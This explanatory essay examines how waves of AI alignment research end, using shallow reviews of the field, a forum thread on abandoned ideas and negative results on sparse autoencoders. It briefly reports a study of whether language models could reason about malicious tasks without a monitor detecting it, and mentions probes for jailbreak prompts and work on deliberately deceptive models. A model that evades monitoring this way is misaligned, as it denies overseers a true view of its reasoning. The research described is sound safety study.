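# How waves of alignment research end: published negative results or silent fading

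## What counts as the end of a research wave

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and how to check whether they do. It includes training methods, tests of finished models, attempts to interpret a model's internal workings, and mathematical theory about agents. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, has one chapter on learning from feedback and another on assurance, which includes safety evaluations.

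A research wave is a period in which many researchers take up one alignment topic within a few years and then most of them leave it. They may leave behind a paper with disappointing numbers, a forum post, a new name for the same idea, or nothing public at all. The record matters most to newcomers, who may spend months on a failed method if they cannot find out that it failed.

A wave is the group of people working on a topic, whereas a research agenda is a set of papers and projects that share a method or an aim, often spread over several groups. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of publications into roughly 70 agendas and notes that some are held together only by shared leaders and collaborators. Some agendas have a clear centre, while others are enormous and leaderless, and their contributors may not think of themselves as part of an agenda. A wave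 can end while its agenda continues, for example when two hundred people leave a topic and five carry on.

"Most of them leave" has no exact threshold. The number of people still working on a topic is a better measure than the topic's share of the field, though much harder to get. The share can fall even when nobody leaves. Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, so a topic that yields thirty papers every year would lose about 42% of its share in three years.

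### Where the work appears

Alignment research appears in several kinds of venue. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal, described them in a 2026 post about its planned features. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field's problems. Machine-learning conferences are faster but, in the founders' view, give too much weight to short-term capabilities. Workshops produce no formal publication. Technical reports, forum posts, and preprints (papers posted on servers such as arXiv before or instead of journal publication) receive only informal review.

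The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set a separate timetable for alignment papers at its 2026 conference, with full papers due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November.

Forum posts appear at once, and much of the field's discussion takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a general forum where newcomers can also post. Its team built and runs the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for established researchers. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 question-and-answer page on the Alignment Forum, put the number of members who could post without review at 50 to 100 and stated the hope that the site would become "the archive and library of the field". Every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, so tallying the two sites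 separately counts those posts twice.

Forums carry a large part of the written output. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an attempt to collect the whole literature, gathered 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. Laboratories also publish on their own sites, such as the AI company Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Other writing stays in shared documents, chat servers and internal memos that outsiders never see.

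### Negative, null and inconclusive results

A negative result is a finding that a method does not do what its developers hoped, or does no better than a simpler one. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) uses a broader definition that includes any result that disagrees with the researchers' hypothesis. A negative result also need not come from an experiment. The Alignment Journal's 2026 statement of scope lists impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can state.

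A negative result can also be welcome. *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, a post on Anthropic's blog, describes research into whether models could reason about malicious tasks without detection. The researchers found that monitoring both the reasoning and the output prevented this, which is good news for anyone who hopes to supervise such models.

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) formally defines positive and negative results. The usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is positive if the researchers can reject that hypothesis and negative if they cannot. This definition is too coarse for judging whether a line of work is finished, because researchers can fail to reject the hypothesis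 for quite different reasons.

Suppose a team builds a detector that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and flags false answers. Half of the test answers are false, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The baseline, the simpler method used for comparison, is a second model that judges each answer just by reading it. The team decides in advance that a gain of less than three percentage points over the baseline would not justify the effort of using the detector.

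Suppose the team tests the detector and the baseline on separate sets of 5,000 answers, and each is right 80% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points. The detector works, since 80% is far above guessing, but it did no better than the baseline, and the test was large enough to make a three-point gain implausible.

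Suppose instead that the detector scores 50.3% on its 5,000 answers, with an interval from 48.9% to 51.7%. Whatever the detector reads has little or nothing to do with falsehood. This is a null result, a kind of negative result in which a test finds no detectable effect. It leaves nothing to build on, whereas the detector with 80% accuracy had found a real signal that somebody might still put to another use.

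Finally, suppose the team could test only 50 answers per method. The detector gets 84% and the baseline 80%, and the interval for the difference runs from −11 to +19 points. The detector could be much worse than the baseline or a large advance, and the experiment was too weak to settle which. Yet the result of the significance test is "no significant difference", the same as when both methods scored 80% on 5,000 answers, and both results count as negative under the definition that Karl and colleagues use.

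Statisticians have complained about this confusion for decades, mostly in medical trials. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recommends comparing the confidence interval with the smallest difference that would matter, as above, because the p-value alone cannot distinguish a negative outcome from an inconclusive one.

Weak tests can look like confirmation. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) describes a large project that repeated cancer biology experiments and counted a replication as successful if neither the original nor the repeat found a significant effect. By this rule, 11 of 15 passed. Smaller repeats pass more easily because they are less likely to find a significant effect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that inconclusive results should be labeled as such rather than forced into support or rejection.

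The distinction matters because people use "dead end" to mean a line of work that would fail again if someone repeated it under the same conditions. The two large hypothetical tests would be fair evidence of a dead end, but the small one would not, even if everyone on the team quit the next day. A dead end is also limited to those conditions, because a detector that finds nothing in a small model might find something in a larger one.

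### Four endings and a test for sorting them

In a documented ending, researchers stop, say so publicly and give the evidence that led them to stop. In an announced ending, they say publicly that they have stopped but don't give evidence that would show others why. Absorption means the idea continues under another name or as part of ordinary practice. Silent fading means output on the topic stops and nobody can find a public statement of the reason.

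We can sort most cases by asking, in order, whether there is a public statement that work stopped, whether the statement includes a reason, whether it includes evidence, and whether the idea continues elsewhere.

| Ending | Statement that work stopped | Reason | Evidence | Idea continues elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Announced | Yes | Sometimes | No | Possibly |
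| Absorption | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none | Yes |
| Silent fading | None found | None found | None found | No sign found |

The main distinction is between a reason and evidence. "The approach no longer seemed promising" is a reason, which readers can believe or not, but they cannot learn from it what to avoid. Evidence is something people outside the team could check, such as an experiment, a proof, a counterexample, or a description of the team's attempts detailed enough for others to repeat them.

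Some cases need two labels. If one team publishes its evidence and stops while another continues the idea under a new name, the first team's work has a documented ending, but the idea has been absorbed. Different groups' work within one wave can also end in different ways.

A case is harder to classify when a group publishes a negative result, never says that it is stopping, and publishes nothing more on the topic. Under these definitions it counts as silent fading, with a note that a negative result exists. This may seem harsh on a group that did publish, but the published result doesn't explain why the group left, and any other label would mean inventing a motive. Cases like this are part of why *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 index of the field, criticized the lack of common knowledge about what researchers had abandoned and why.

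### Whether failure was published, and whether it made people leave

Discussions of abandoned research often don't separate whether anyone published negative results from whether negative results made people leave, though either can be true without the other.

A wave can outlast a published failure because researchers may blame the failure on one model or implementation, or value the method for a purpose the experiment didn't test. Whether a failure is published at all may depend on who finds it. Karl and colleagues distinguish negative results about a new method, which its inventors would have to report, from negative results about an existing method that others thought was good. They suggest that the second kind are better regarded and published more often. If that holds for alignment, the public record will overrepresent critics who test a popular method, and who may never have been part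 of the wave, relative to researchers inside it whose own variants failed.

A negative result can also be the whole reason researchers leave, even if it is never published. Karl and colleagues note that when a new method does not beat the best existing one, researchers may quickly abandon the work because it is unlikely to be published. The result then stays in the file drawer, the body of finished but unpublished studies.

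A wave can also end without any failure, because grants run out, people change jobs, or a fresher topic comes along. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a polemical post-mortem of the field, argues that researchers take up problems because they are easy to work on, whether or not they are the important ones. The essay concedes that many people in the field would dispute this. But if ease is even part of what attracts researchers, an easier related topic is enough to draw them away. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the founders of the Alignment Journal make the milder point that trends and hype can misdirect reviewers' attention on preprint servers and forums.

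When many researchers leave a topic after a negative paper, the paper may have persuaded them, or a more attractive subject may have appeared around the same time. The best evidence is what they said about their reasons, preferably when they left. Even that is imperfect, because people may cite the evidence when they were really following everyone else, since it sounds more dignified.

### Why silence is hard to establish

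Calling a case silent fading means claiming that no negative result was published, and that claim can be no more reliable than the search behind it. As in the invented experiment with 50 answers, finding nothing is weak evidence if the method would probably have missed what was there.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all ended waves left a public statement somewhere, and that a search finds 80% of the statements that exist. If the search turns up nothing, there is still a 17% chance that a statement exists (0.5 × 0.2, divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5). With a search that finds only 40% of statements, that chance rises to about 38%.

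Searches in this field probably miss a lot. *Researching Alignment Research* shows an apparent fall in arXiv papers after 2019, which came from a gap in its own data collection. Keyword searches can also miss work that uses different terms. Arb Research searched arXiv for "AI alignment" and "AI safety", and also for "steerability", because some academics prefer that term. If researchers rename a topic, a search for the old name will miss their later papers. Arb Research also used language models to sort more than 3,000 links, found that the automatic pass had systematic omissions, and went through the links again by hand.

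Even a careful search of public sources misses private work. Arb Research relies only on public information and mostly leaves out privately circulated documents and chat servers. A team may have written up why its project failed and shown the account only to colleagues, and an outsider cannot distinguish that from a project that faded silently. Work may also be continuing inside a company that has stopped publishing on it, in which case it has not ended.

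A topic can also seem inactive for half a year while its last papers are under review. Under the AAAI schedule, more than three months passed between submission and decision, and a rejected paper would then go through review again elsewhere.

Finally, an agenda may continue after the team working on it disbands. Arb Research describes the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as many-to-many, so the closure of one group is only weak evidence that its agenda has ended. Former members may continue the work elsewhere, or other researchers may take it up without citing the original. The most direct way to check is to ask people who worked on the agenda. Arb Research did this for most of the agendas that seemed to have gone quiet, asking whether it had missed anything, and also sent its draft to dozens of specialists. It still warned readers that the omission of a paper or researcher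 is not strong evidence that they are irrelevant.

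## What surveys of inactive agendas record

Arb Research asked researchers about agendas that seemed to have gone quiet while it was preparing the third edition of a yearly index of the field. The LessWrong user technicalities co-wrote the first two editions, which appeared on 27 November 2023 and 29 December 2024. The third followed in December 2025. Most of each edition describes live agendas, but the compilers also track work that has stopped. A newcomer who wants to know whether somebody has already tried an idea might well look there first.

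### How the compilers worked

A 2023 survey of live alignment agendas covered any agenda that its two compilers had heard of and that at least one person had worked on recently. They used public documents and, where they could, private correspondence, and they warned that the survey probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. One of them said that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

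For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a team of five started from the 2023 list. They moved an agenda under a separate heading if they found no public output from it that year, and put agendas they knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard". They also searched arXiv and conference papers, collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. Their stated criterion for including new work was "vibes", and they spent about an hour on each entry.

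For 2025, Arb Research increased the time it spent on each entry to about two hours. It processed every arXiv paper on alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter posts.

The first edition had about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third 800. Most of this growth probably comes from wider searching. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by 20% a year, which would be 44% between 2023 and 2025, but the number of links quadrupled over that period. An agenda that first appears in a later edition may therefore be old work that the compilers had previously missed.

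A survey can also omit an agenda that is still active. The 2023 edition listed "social-instinct AGI", Steve Byrnes's one-person agenda on the brain circuits behind human social instincts. The 2024 edition left it out. Byrnes pointed this out in the comments, linking to an account of his current work, and the compilers restored the entry. Before the correction, anyone comparing the two editions to find out which agendas had died would have counted his among them.

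A year without publications is weak evidence too that an agenda has ended. The 2023 edition lists "nothing public" under that year's outputs for the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was trying to formalise explanations of what neural networks do. Under the 2024 rule, the team would have been listed among the agendas without outputs. But it was still working, and the 2024 edition lists five outputs from it.

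The 2024 compilers called an agenda "an odd unit", partly because it leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto. A project that fails before anyone has written a manifesto for it never gets listed as an active agenda, so it is unlikely to be listed later as an inactive one.

### The 2023 Graveyard

The earliest list of inactive work is in *Appendices to the live agendas*, which technicalities and a co-author posted alongside the 2023 edition. Its "Graveyard" section lists about 17 "ideas which seem to be dead", some with a short note and others only by name.

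The table sorts these entries by what their wording tells a reader. The categories and counts are not the compilers' own.

| What the entry contains | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| A successor, or a remark that the idea continues | 9 |
| A pointer or gloss with an unclear meaning | 2 |
| Only a name, at most with an author or a definition | 6 |
| A reason for stopping | 0 |
| A negative result | 0 |

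The coding is based only on the visible text of each entry, not on any links. An entry that gives only a name may link to a critique or a retrospective, which would move it to another row. The two zeros therefore apply only to the list's visible text, and evidence may exist elsewhere.

The nine entries in the top row are an odd fit for a list of inactive agendas. The compilers wrote that oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, had spread across nearly all work on language models rather than died out. They took a similar view of tool AI, software that people use for a task and that does not act on its own. EleutherAI, an open research collective, had apparently stopped working on AI assistants for alignment researchers, but others had not. Ajeya Cotra's proposal to practise alignment on models that outperform people at narrow tasks had perhaps continued as scalable oversight, the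 study of how people can supervise systems more capable than they are.

For provably beneficial AI, the compilers pointed to two newer programmes that seek formal guarantees. For HCH, an idealised scheme in which a person answers questions with help from copies of the same process, they pointed to a newer proposal called QACI. The other three entries were amplification, debate and impact measures, each listed with its replacement. In the terms used earlier, most of the nine ideas listed as dead look like cases of absorption, because the compilers thought they had survived in some form.

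However, a named successor is weaker evidence of survival than it looks. The note on impact measures points to "power aversion", but later in the same appendix the compilers described the state of power-aversion research at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, as unknown. They also wrote that debate was now called "Critiques and ERO". ERO evidently stands for externalised reasoning oversight, supervising a model through the reasoning it writes out. A year later, the 2024 compilers listed Anthropic's agenda of that name among agendas without public outputs.

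Researchers were actively working on the same idea in 2025, under other names and at other companies. Arb Research lists three papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Researchers were also studying debate under its old name, and the 2025 edition includes at least five papers with "debate" in the title. A newcomer who read the 2023 Graveyard and avoided both topics would have missed a good deal of later work.

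One of the two unclear entries reads only "MIRI youngbloods (see Hebbar)", which refers to young researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main 2023 review lists Hebbar as a past member of a small group that studied how an AI system's abilities might suddenly outrun its alignment, and it gives a postmortem as the group's output for the year. If the entry refers to that group, this may be a documented ending. The other entry is a project on robots that communicate their objectives, with the note "early stage interp?". The compilers may have meant that interpretability research had taken over the project, or only that the project resembled such research. If both entries were moved to the top row, 11 of the 17 would count as continuing.

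That leaves six names:

- ambitious value learning, or inferring human values well enough for an AI system to act on them
- market making, a proposal by Evan Hubinger related to debate
- logical inductors
- quantilizers
- interpretability work at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory
- automating the step in interpretability where researchers propose hypotheses

The first and fifth have question marks, so the compilers were not even certain that these had ended.

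These six are the best candidates for silent fading, but a name alone doesn't show what happened to an agenda. Logical inductors, for example, assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and work on them may have slowed because the main mathematical result was complete.

The survey's format partly explains why it records so little about how agendas end. In the 2024 edition, most live agendas have a standard entry that lists the aim, researchers, estimated staff, the year's outputs, funding and any published critiques, though the critiques field is often empty. Inactive agendas have no such entry and no field for why they ended.

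The critiques listed in a survey also need to be checked and updated. One reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reported that a critique of QACI no longer opened, apparently because its author had deleted it, and suggested removing the link. Another noticed that a listed critique of a different agenda was actually a summary of it.

### Teams, places and names on the 2024 lists

The 2024 compilers improved on the single Graveyard by separating agendas "without public outputs this year" from those "known to be inactive". An agenda on the first list may still be active, since the compilers only failed to find public outputs from it that year. The return of reasoning oversight suggests that a newcomer should treat the two lists differently. The first list names Anthropic's reasoning work and xAI's work on Tensor Programs, a mathematical theory of large neural networks.

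The second list is harder to use because its entries are mostly institutions and groups, whereas those in the 2023 Graveyard were mostly ideas. It also includes 14 people under the label "Old-school OpenAI". The rest of the review often shows what became of an entry.

| Entry in the 2024 Graveyard | Kind of thing | What else the 2024 review records |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Research institute | No note |
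| Agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | One organisation's theory programme | Some members continue alignment work elsewhere |
| AGI Readiness Team at OpenAI | Team | Mission Alignment, a cross-company group |
| "OpenAI Superalignment Team" | Name | Related work in other OpenAI groups |
| Krueger Lab, Cambridge | University laboratory | A live entry for the Krueger Lab at Mila |
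| Work on language-model interactions by the Alignment of Complex Systems Group | One group's project | A live entry for other work by the group's Jan Kulveit |

The review lists David Krueger's laboratory as inactive because its presence in Cambridge ended. The same review has an active entry for the Krueger Lab at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with two papers from 2024. A tally of inactive agendas that counted the laboratory as a failed line of research would therefore be wrong.

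The compilers were probably well placed to explain the last entry in the table. In June 2022, technicalities and Jan Kulveit announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Group, which wanted to study what happens when many language models interact, for example through manipulation or conflict. In 2023 the compilers estimated that four people worked on this project, with about $300,000. In 2024 they listed it in the Graveyard without giving a reason. The reason may have been mundane, such as a change in funding or staff. But since the compilers gave no reason even for work they were close to, the blanks elsewhere on the list can't all come from lack of information.

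The 2025 edition lists Google DeepMind's published decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, among the company's outputs for the year. This placement is reasonable because the decision came with a report of experiments, but a reader who checks only the lists of inactive work could miss a documented ending.

### The dispute over Superalignment

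A 2023 survey listed OpenAI's Superalignment team as a live agenda, with perhaps 30 full-time staff and about $100 million worth of computing power. The team wanted to be ready to align an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, and then to have that system help with the remaining problems.

The Graveyard entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* refers to "the name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'". A reader asked in the comments whether the team had gone as well as the name. One of the compilers replied that the name was distinct from the work, and that the people continuing the agenda overlapped with the old team but were not the same group.

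The reader was not satisfied. According to press coverage, the team had been fully dissolved, and Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and other central people had left OpenAI. Leike had also claimed that the company was failing to provide the computing power it had promised. The reader had seen no new OpenAI work towards an automated alignment researcher, but admitted to knowing only what the press had reported. The compiler answered that OpenAI's Alignment Science group was doing relevant work and, more importantly, that other parts of the community were still pursuing the agenda even though the team was gone, and the reader agreed at once.

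The two didn't really disagree about the facts, but they were using the same name for different things. A reader who took the entry literally would think that OpenAI had renamed a team, and would miss the departures, while a reader who took it to cover the agenda would think that researchers had given up on automating alignment research. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI, but listed automated alignment research among the safety work at Google DeepMind and named Leike as head of a Scalable Alignment team at Anthropic.

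The public explanation concerns resources. If Leike's complaint was right, the team might have struggled however good its method was. A newcomer could therefore read a complete account of why the team closed and still not know whether the method works.

The surveys, read with their corrections, are fair evidence that public activity by a particular group, or under a particular name, had stopped by a certain date, though poor evidence that the idea itself had been abandoned. They contain almost nothing on why people stopped working on it.

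### Ideas that are "approximately" abandoned

Even the claim that people have stopped is open to dispute, as a LessWrong thread about abandoned alignment ideas shows. The replies refer to coding agents and to language models that write proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, which puts the thread later than the 2023 Graveyard. A user asked which ideas had been "approximately" abandoned and suggested six:

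- impact measures
- quantilizers and other safe optimisers
- market making
- STEM AI, which would be trained on science and engineering but kept ignorant of people
- microscope AI, in which people study a model to learn what it knows and do not let it act
- CIRL, a formal model in which a machine learns a person's goals by cooperating with them

One respondent asked whether "abandoned" meant that researchers had been right to drop the idea or only that they seemed to have dropped it. The user meant the latter. Lists of abandoned ideas rarely make this distinction, though a newcomer looking for neglected ideas would need it. The same respondent thought microscope AI was still a good idea and expected researchers to return to it once training runs became clearly dangerous.

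Three of the roughly eight replies from other users disputed that an idea on the list had been abandoned. One said that market making was no more abandoned than amplification or debate. Another cited models that write code and proofs as evidence that people still wanted what microscope AI was meant to provide. The third argued that developers had accidentally reinvented quantilizers by using a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour.

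The third reply describes a form of absorption that would be very hard to detect in a survey. According to the respondent, developers adopted the penalty mainly because outputs became incoherent without it, so they had no reason to cite the older safety literature. The respondent added that developers might drop the penalty, or weaken it over many rounds of training, without noticing that they were losing a safety property. The idea could then disappear a second time with no record that it had been in use.

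Other respondents accepted the premise. One added HCH to the list. Another added regulatory thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, and thought these no longer made sense because algorithms were improving so quickly. A third agreed that researchers had largely abandoned CIRL.

Respondents in the thread also gave reasons, which are missing from the wording of the 2023 Graveyard. The respondent who defended market making said that all such methods of scalable oversight were hard to get working. The one who agreed about CIRL thought it was basically the right idea, but hard to make robust when the model of the person is wrong. Both explanations are plausible, and both came from a single informal question, but neither respondent described an experiment or an attempted fix.

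## Negative results published as experiments: sparse autoencoders and unsupervised truth probes

The public record on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is much fuller than a Graveyard entry. In 2025, researchers who had helped develop the method published experiments in which it performed worse than a simpler one. A team at Google DeepMind published its data along with an announcement that it would give SAE research lower priority. Other researchers kept publishing on SAEs.

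### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word) in its input. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model used in most of the experiments below, the list has about 3,500 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list in terms that people might find easier to read.

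Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write out the usual form. An encoder f turns the activations h into a longer list z, whose entries are the SAE's features. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those features:

z = f(h)

ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and b is a constant offset. If feature 512 has the value 3, the decoder adds three times the 512th direction. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss small:

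L = average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, where Ω grows as more features become active and λ sets the weight of Ω in the loss.

Suppose Ω counts the active features and λ is 0.01. A reconstruction with 20 active features and an error of 0.50 has a total loss of 0.70 (0.50 + 0.01 × 20). Ten more features might cut the error to 0.45, but the total loss would rise to 0.75, so training favours the reconstruction with 20 features.

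The simplest sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of the feature values, but it also shrinks the values of useful features. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features for each input, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off. One SAE in the experiments below had about a million features, with roughly 193 active at a time.

Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find. They then inspect the passages on which a feature is active and guess what it represents, but they have no list of the model's true concepts to check the guess against. A low loss shows that the SAE compresses activations well, but not that it has found the concepts the model uses. Much of the early research nonetheless went into improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, because it was easy to measure.

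### Why SAE features might make better probes

A linear probe is a simpler tool. Researchers collect activations from prompts that they have already labelled, for example as harmful or harmless, and fit one weight to each entry. The probe's output is

p = σ(w · h + c)

where w is the list of weights, c is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody has to interpret the weights, and running the probe costs very little.

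An SAE probe uses the features z, usually only a few, in place of h. A common method is to pick the k features whose average values differ most between the two classes. The SAE loses some information, so an ordinary linear probe ought to do at least as well on prompts like those in its training data, but researchers hoped SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained the hope in terms of what a probe can learn from its training set. Some patterns are accidents of the particular examples, and enough data makes these harmless. Others are spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training data but fail elsewhere. In an early version of the team's data, for example, some harmless prompts were questions but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks.

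A probe with thousands of weights can easily learn to use such cues. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have features for them. A probe limited to a few features would then have to rely on the concept itself, and should stay more accurate when the prompts changed.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

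Smith and colleagues published the test in March 2025. They wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability research, and seemed to give SAEs a fair chance. They chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They labeled a harmful request "harmful" even if the jailbreak got the model to comply.

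For training, the team took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. The unfamiliar set came from other sources and used jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. To make the task harder, they also turned some harmful requests into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar set used different changes, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

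They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features fit the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

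The researchers' existing SAEs had not been trained on real conversations with the chat model, so they may have lacked the right features. The researchers fine-tuned these SAEs on chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The team also trained ordinary linear probes on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, instead of on a few SAE features. Compared with a probe on the original activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the information the SAE discarded mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. If these are AUROC points, like the other scores, the probe went from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty on the unfamiliar prompts.

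SAEs had one success in the project. The researchers found the question-mark problem by looking at which SAE features best separated the two datasets, and then cleaned the data. This complicates the comparison, because the linear probe benefited from work that an SAE had made easier. The team thought it could probably have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

It is also unclear why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The concepts may exist in the model, but the SAE may learn them badly or miss some. Or the SAE may represent spurious cues as neatly as the real concept, so restricting a probe to a few features would not stop it from relying on those cues. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Some of them would rule out the method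 for this purpose, while others would only mean that SAEs needed more work.

The team had other reasons for changing course besides this experiment. It cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations) and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of some subject), as well as known faults in SAEs, such as missing features, and the shortage of convincing successes. The researchers argued that if SAEs were a large advance, good uses should not be so hard to find. They therefore deprioritised fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and turned to other topics, such as studying models deliberately trained to be deceptive. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but said that SAEs still had uses and that the team might return to the subject if somebody made progress on its main problems.

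The post is a documented ending for this team's work in the sense defined earlier, though a provisional one. It gives the decision, the reasons and enough of the experiment for somebody else to attempt a similar one. The team described the post as a collection of snippets that it "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper", and the published text still had a few to-do notes in place of references. A laboratory progress update could include such rough material, but if a finished paper had been the only option, the harmful-prompt experiment might well have gone unpublished.

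### A larger test, and a reversal

The other main experiment did become a paper. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contained a certain phrase, to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper had printed a headline on its front page. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

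They compared SAE probes with five baselines that used the original activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, a method based on decision trees, and a small neural network. Besides normal conditions, they tested four difficult ones:

- little data, from 1,024 training examples down to 2
- unbalanced classes, with between 5% and 95% positive examples
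- wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- changed prompts, such as the same task in another language, on eight of the datasets

The researchers asked whether adding SAE probes to the five baselines would improve results. In their "quiver of arrows" test, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then scored it on separate test data. Choosing among many methods by their test scores instead would often select one that was merely lucky.

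In normal conditions, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. The researchers could not use the quiver test when labels were wrong or prompts had changed, because the validation data would be a misleading basis for choosing a method. They instead compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, which did better on average.

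An SAE feature can fail when the prompts change. One feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English text, but the feature did not represent the idea of a living room across languages.

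To check whether the method was only immature, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A few months earlier, Kantamneni and Engels had reached a much more favourable conclusion, that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools. Their LessWrong post, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", published under the names Subhash and Josh, reported a two-week project on more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples.

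A method that wins 27% of the time is useful only if you can tell in advance when it will win. Subhash and Josh explained in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this advantage was one of several that disappeared in later work.

| Apparent advantage | Stricter check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets | Choose the method on validation data, without seeing the test scores | The researchers could not reliably pick the better method |
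| SAE features exposed flaws in datasets | Run an ordinary probe over general text and see where it responds most strongly | The ordinary probe exposed the same flaws |
| SAE probes gained from reading the whole prompt | Use a baseline that learns which tokens matter | The SAE probes' win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7% |

The researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and had found the repeated reversals discouraging. Each time, they got the favourable result first and found only with extra work a baseline that removed it. If they had stopped after two weeks, their favourable post would have stayed public without a correction. They added a note at the top of the old post saying that the results were now substantially more negative, and kept the original title visible. Newcomers who find the post through a search will therefore see the correction before the graphs.

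Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on downstream tasks, meaning tasks whose success does not depend on interpretability measures. One found SAE features worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography, and the other found SAEs worse than baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons. They listed only three positive results, each a detailed study of a single example. Researchers had thus written a great many papers on SAEs before many people had tested whether SAEs were better than the alternatives at anything practical. Negative results may have been scarce mostly because few people had run the experiments, rather than because failures went unpublished.

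Some relevant comparisons existed but were easy to overlook. In a reply to Smith and colleagues, one researcher described tests from 2023 of several simple ways to find directions in a model's activations. Subtracting the average activations of one class from those of the other had worked very well. These results appeared only as one figure in a much larger paper, and the researcher thought in hindsight that they should have been a separate paper. The tests did not include SAEs, which were just becoming known, but they would have given later SAE researchers a strong baseline.

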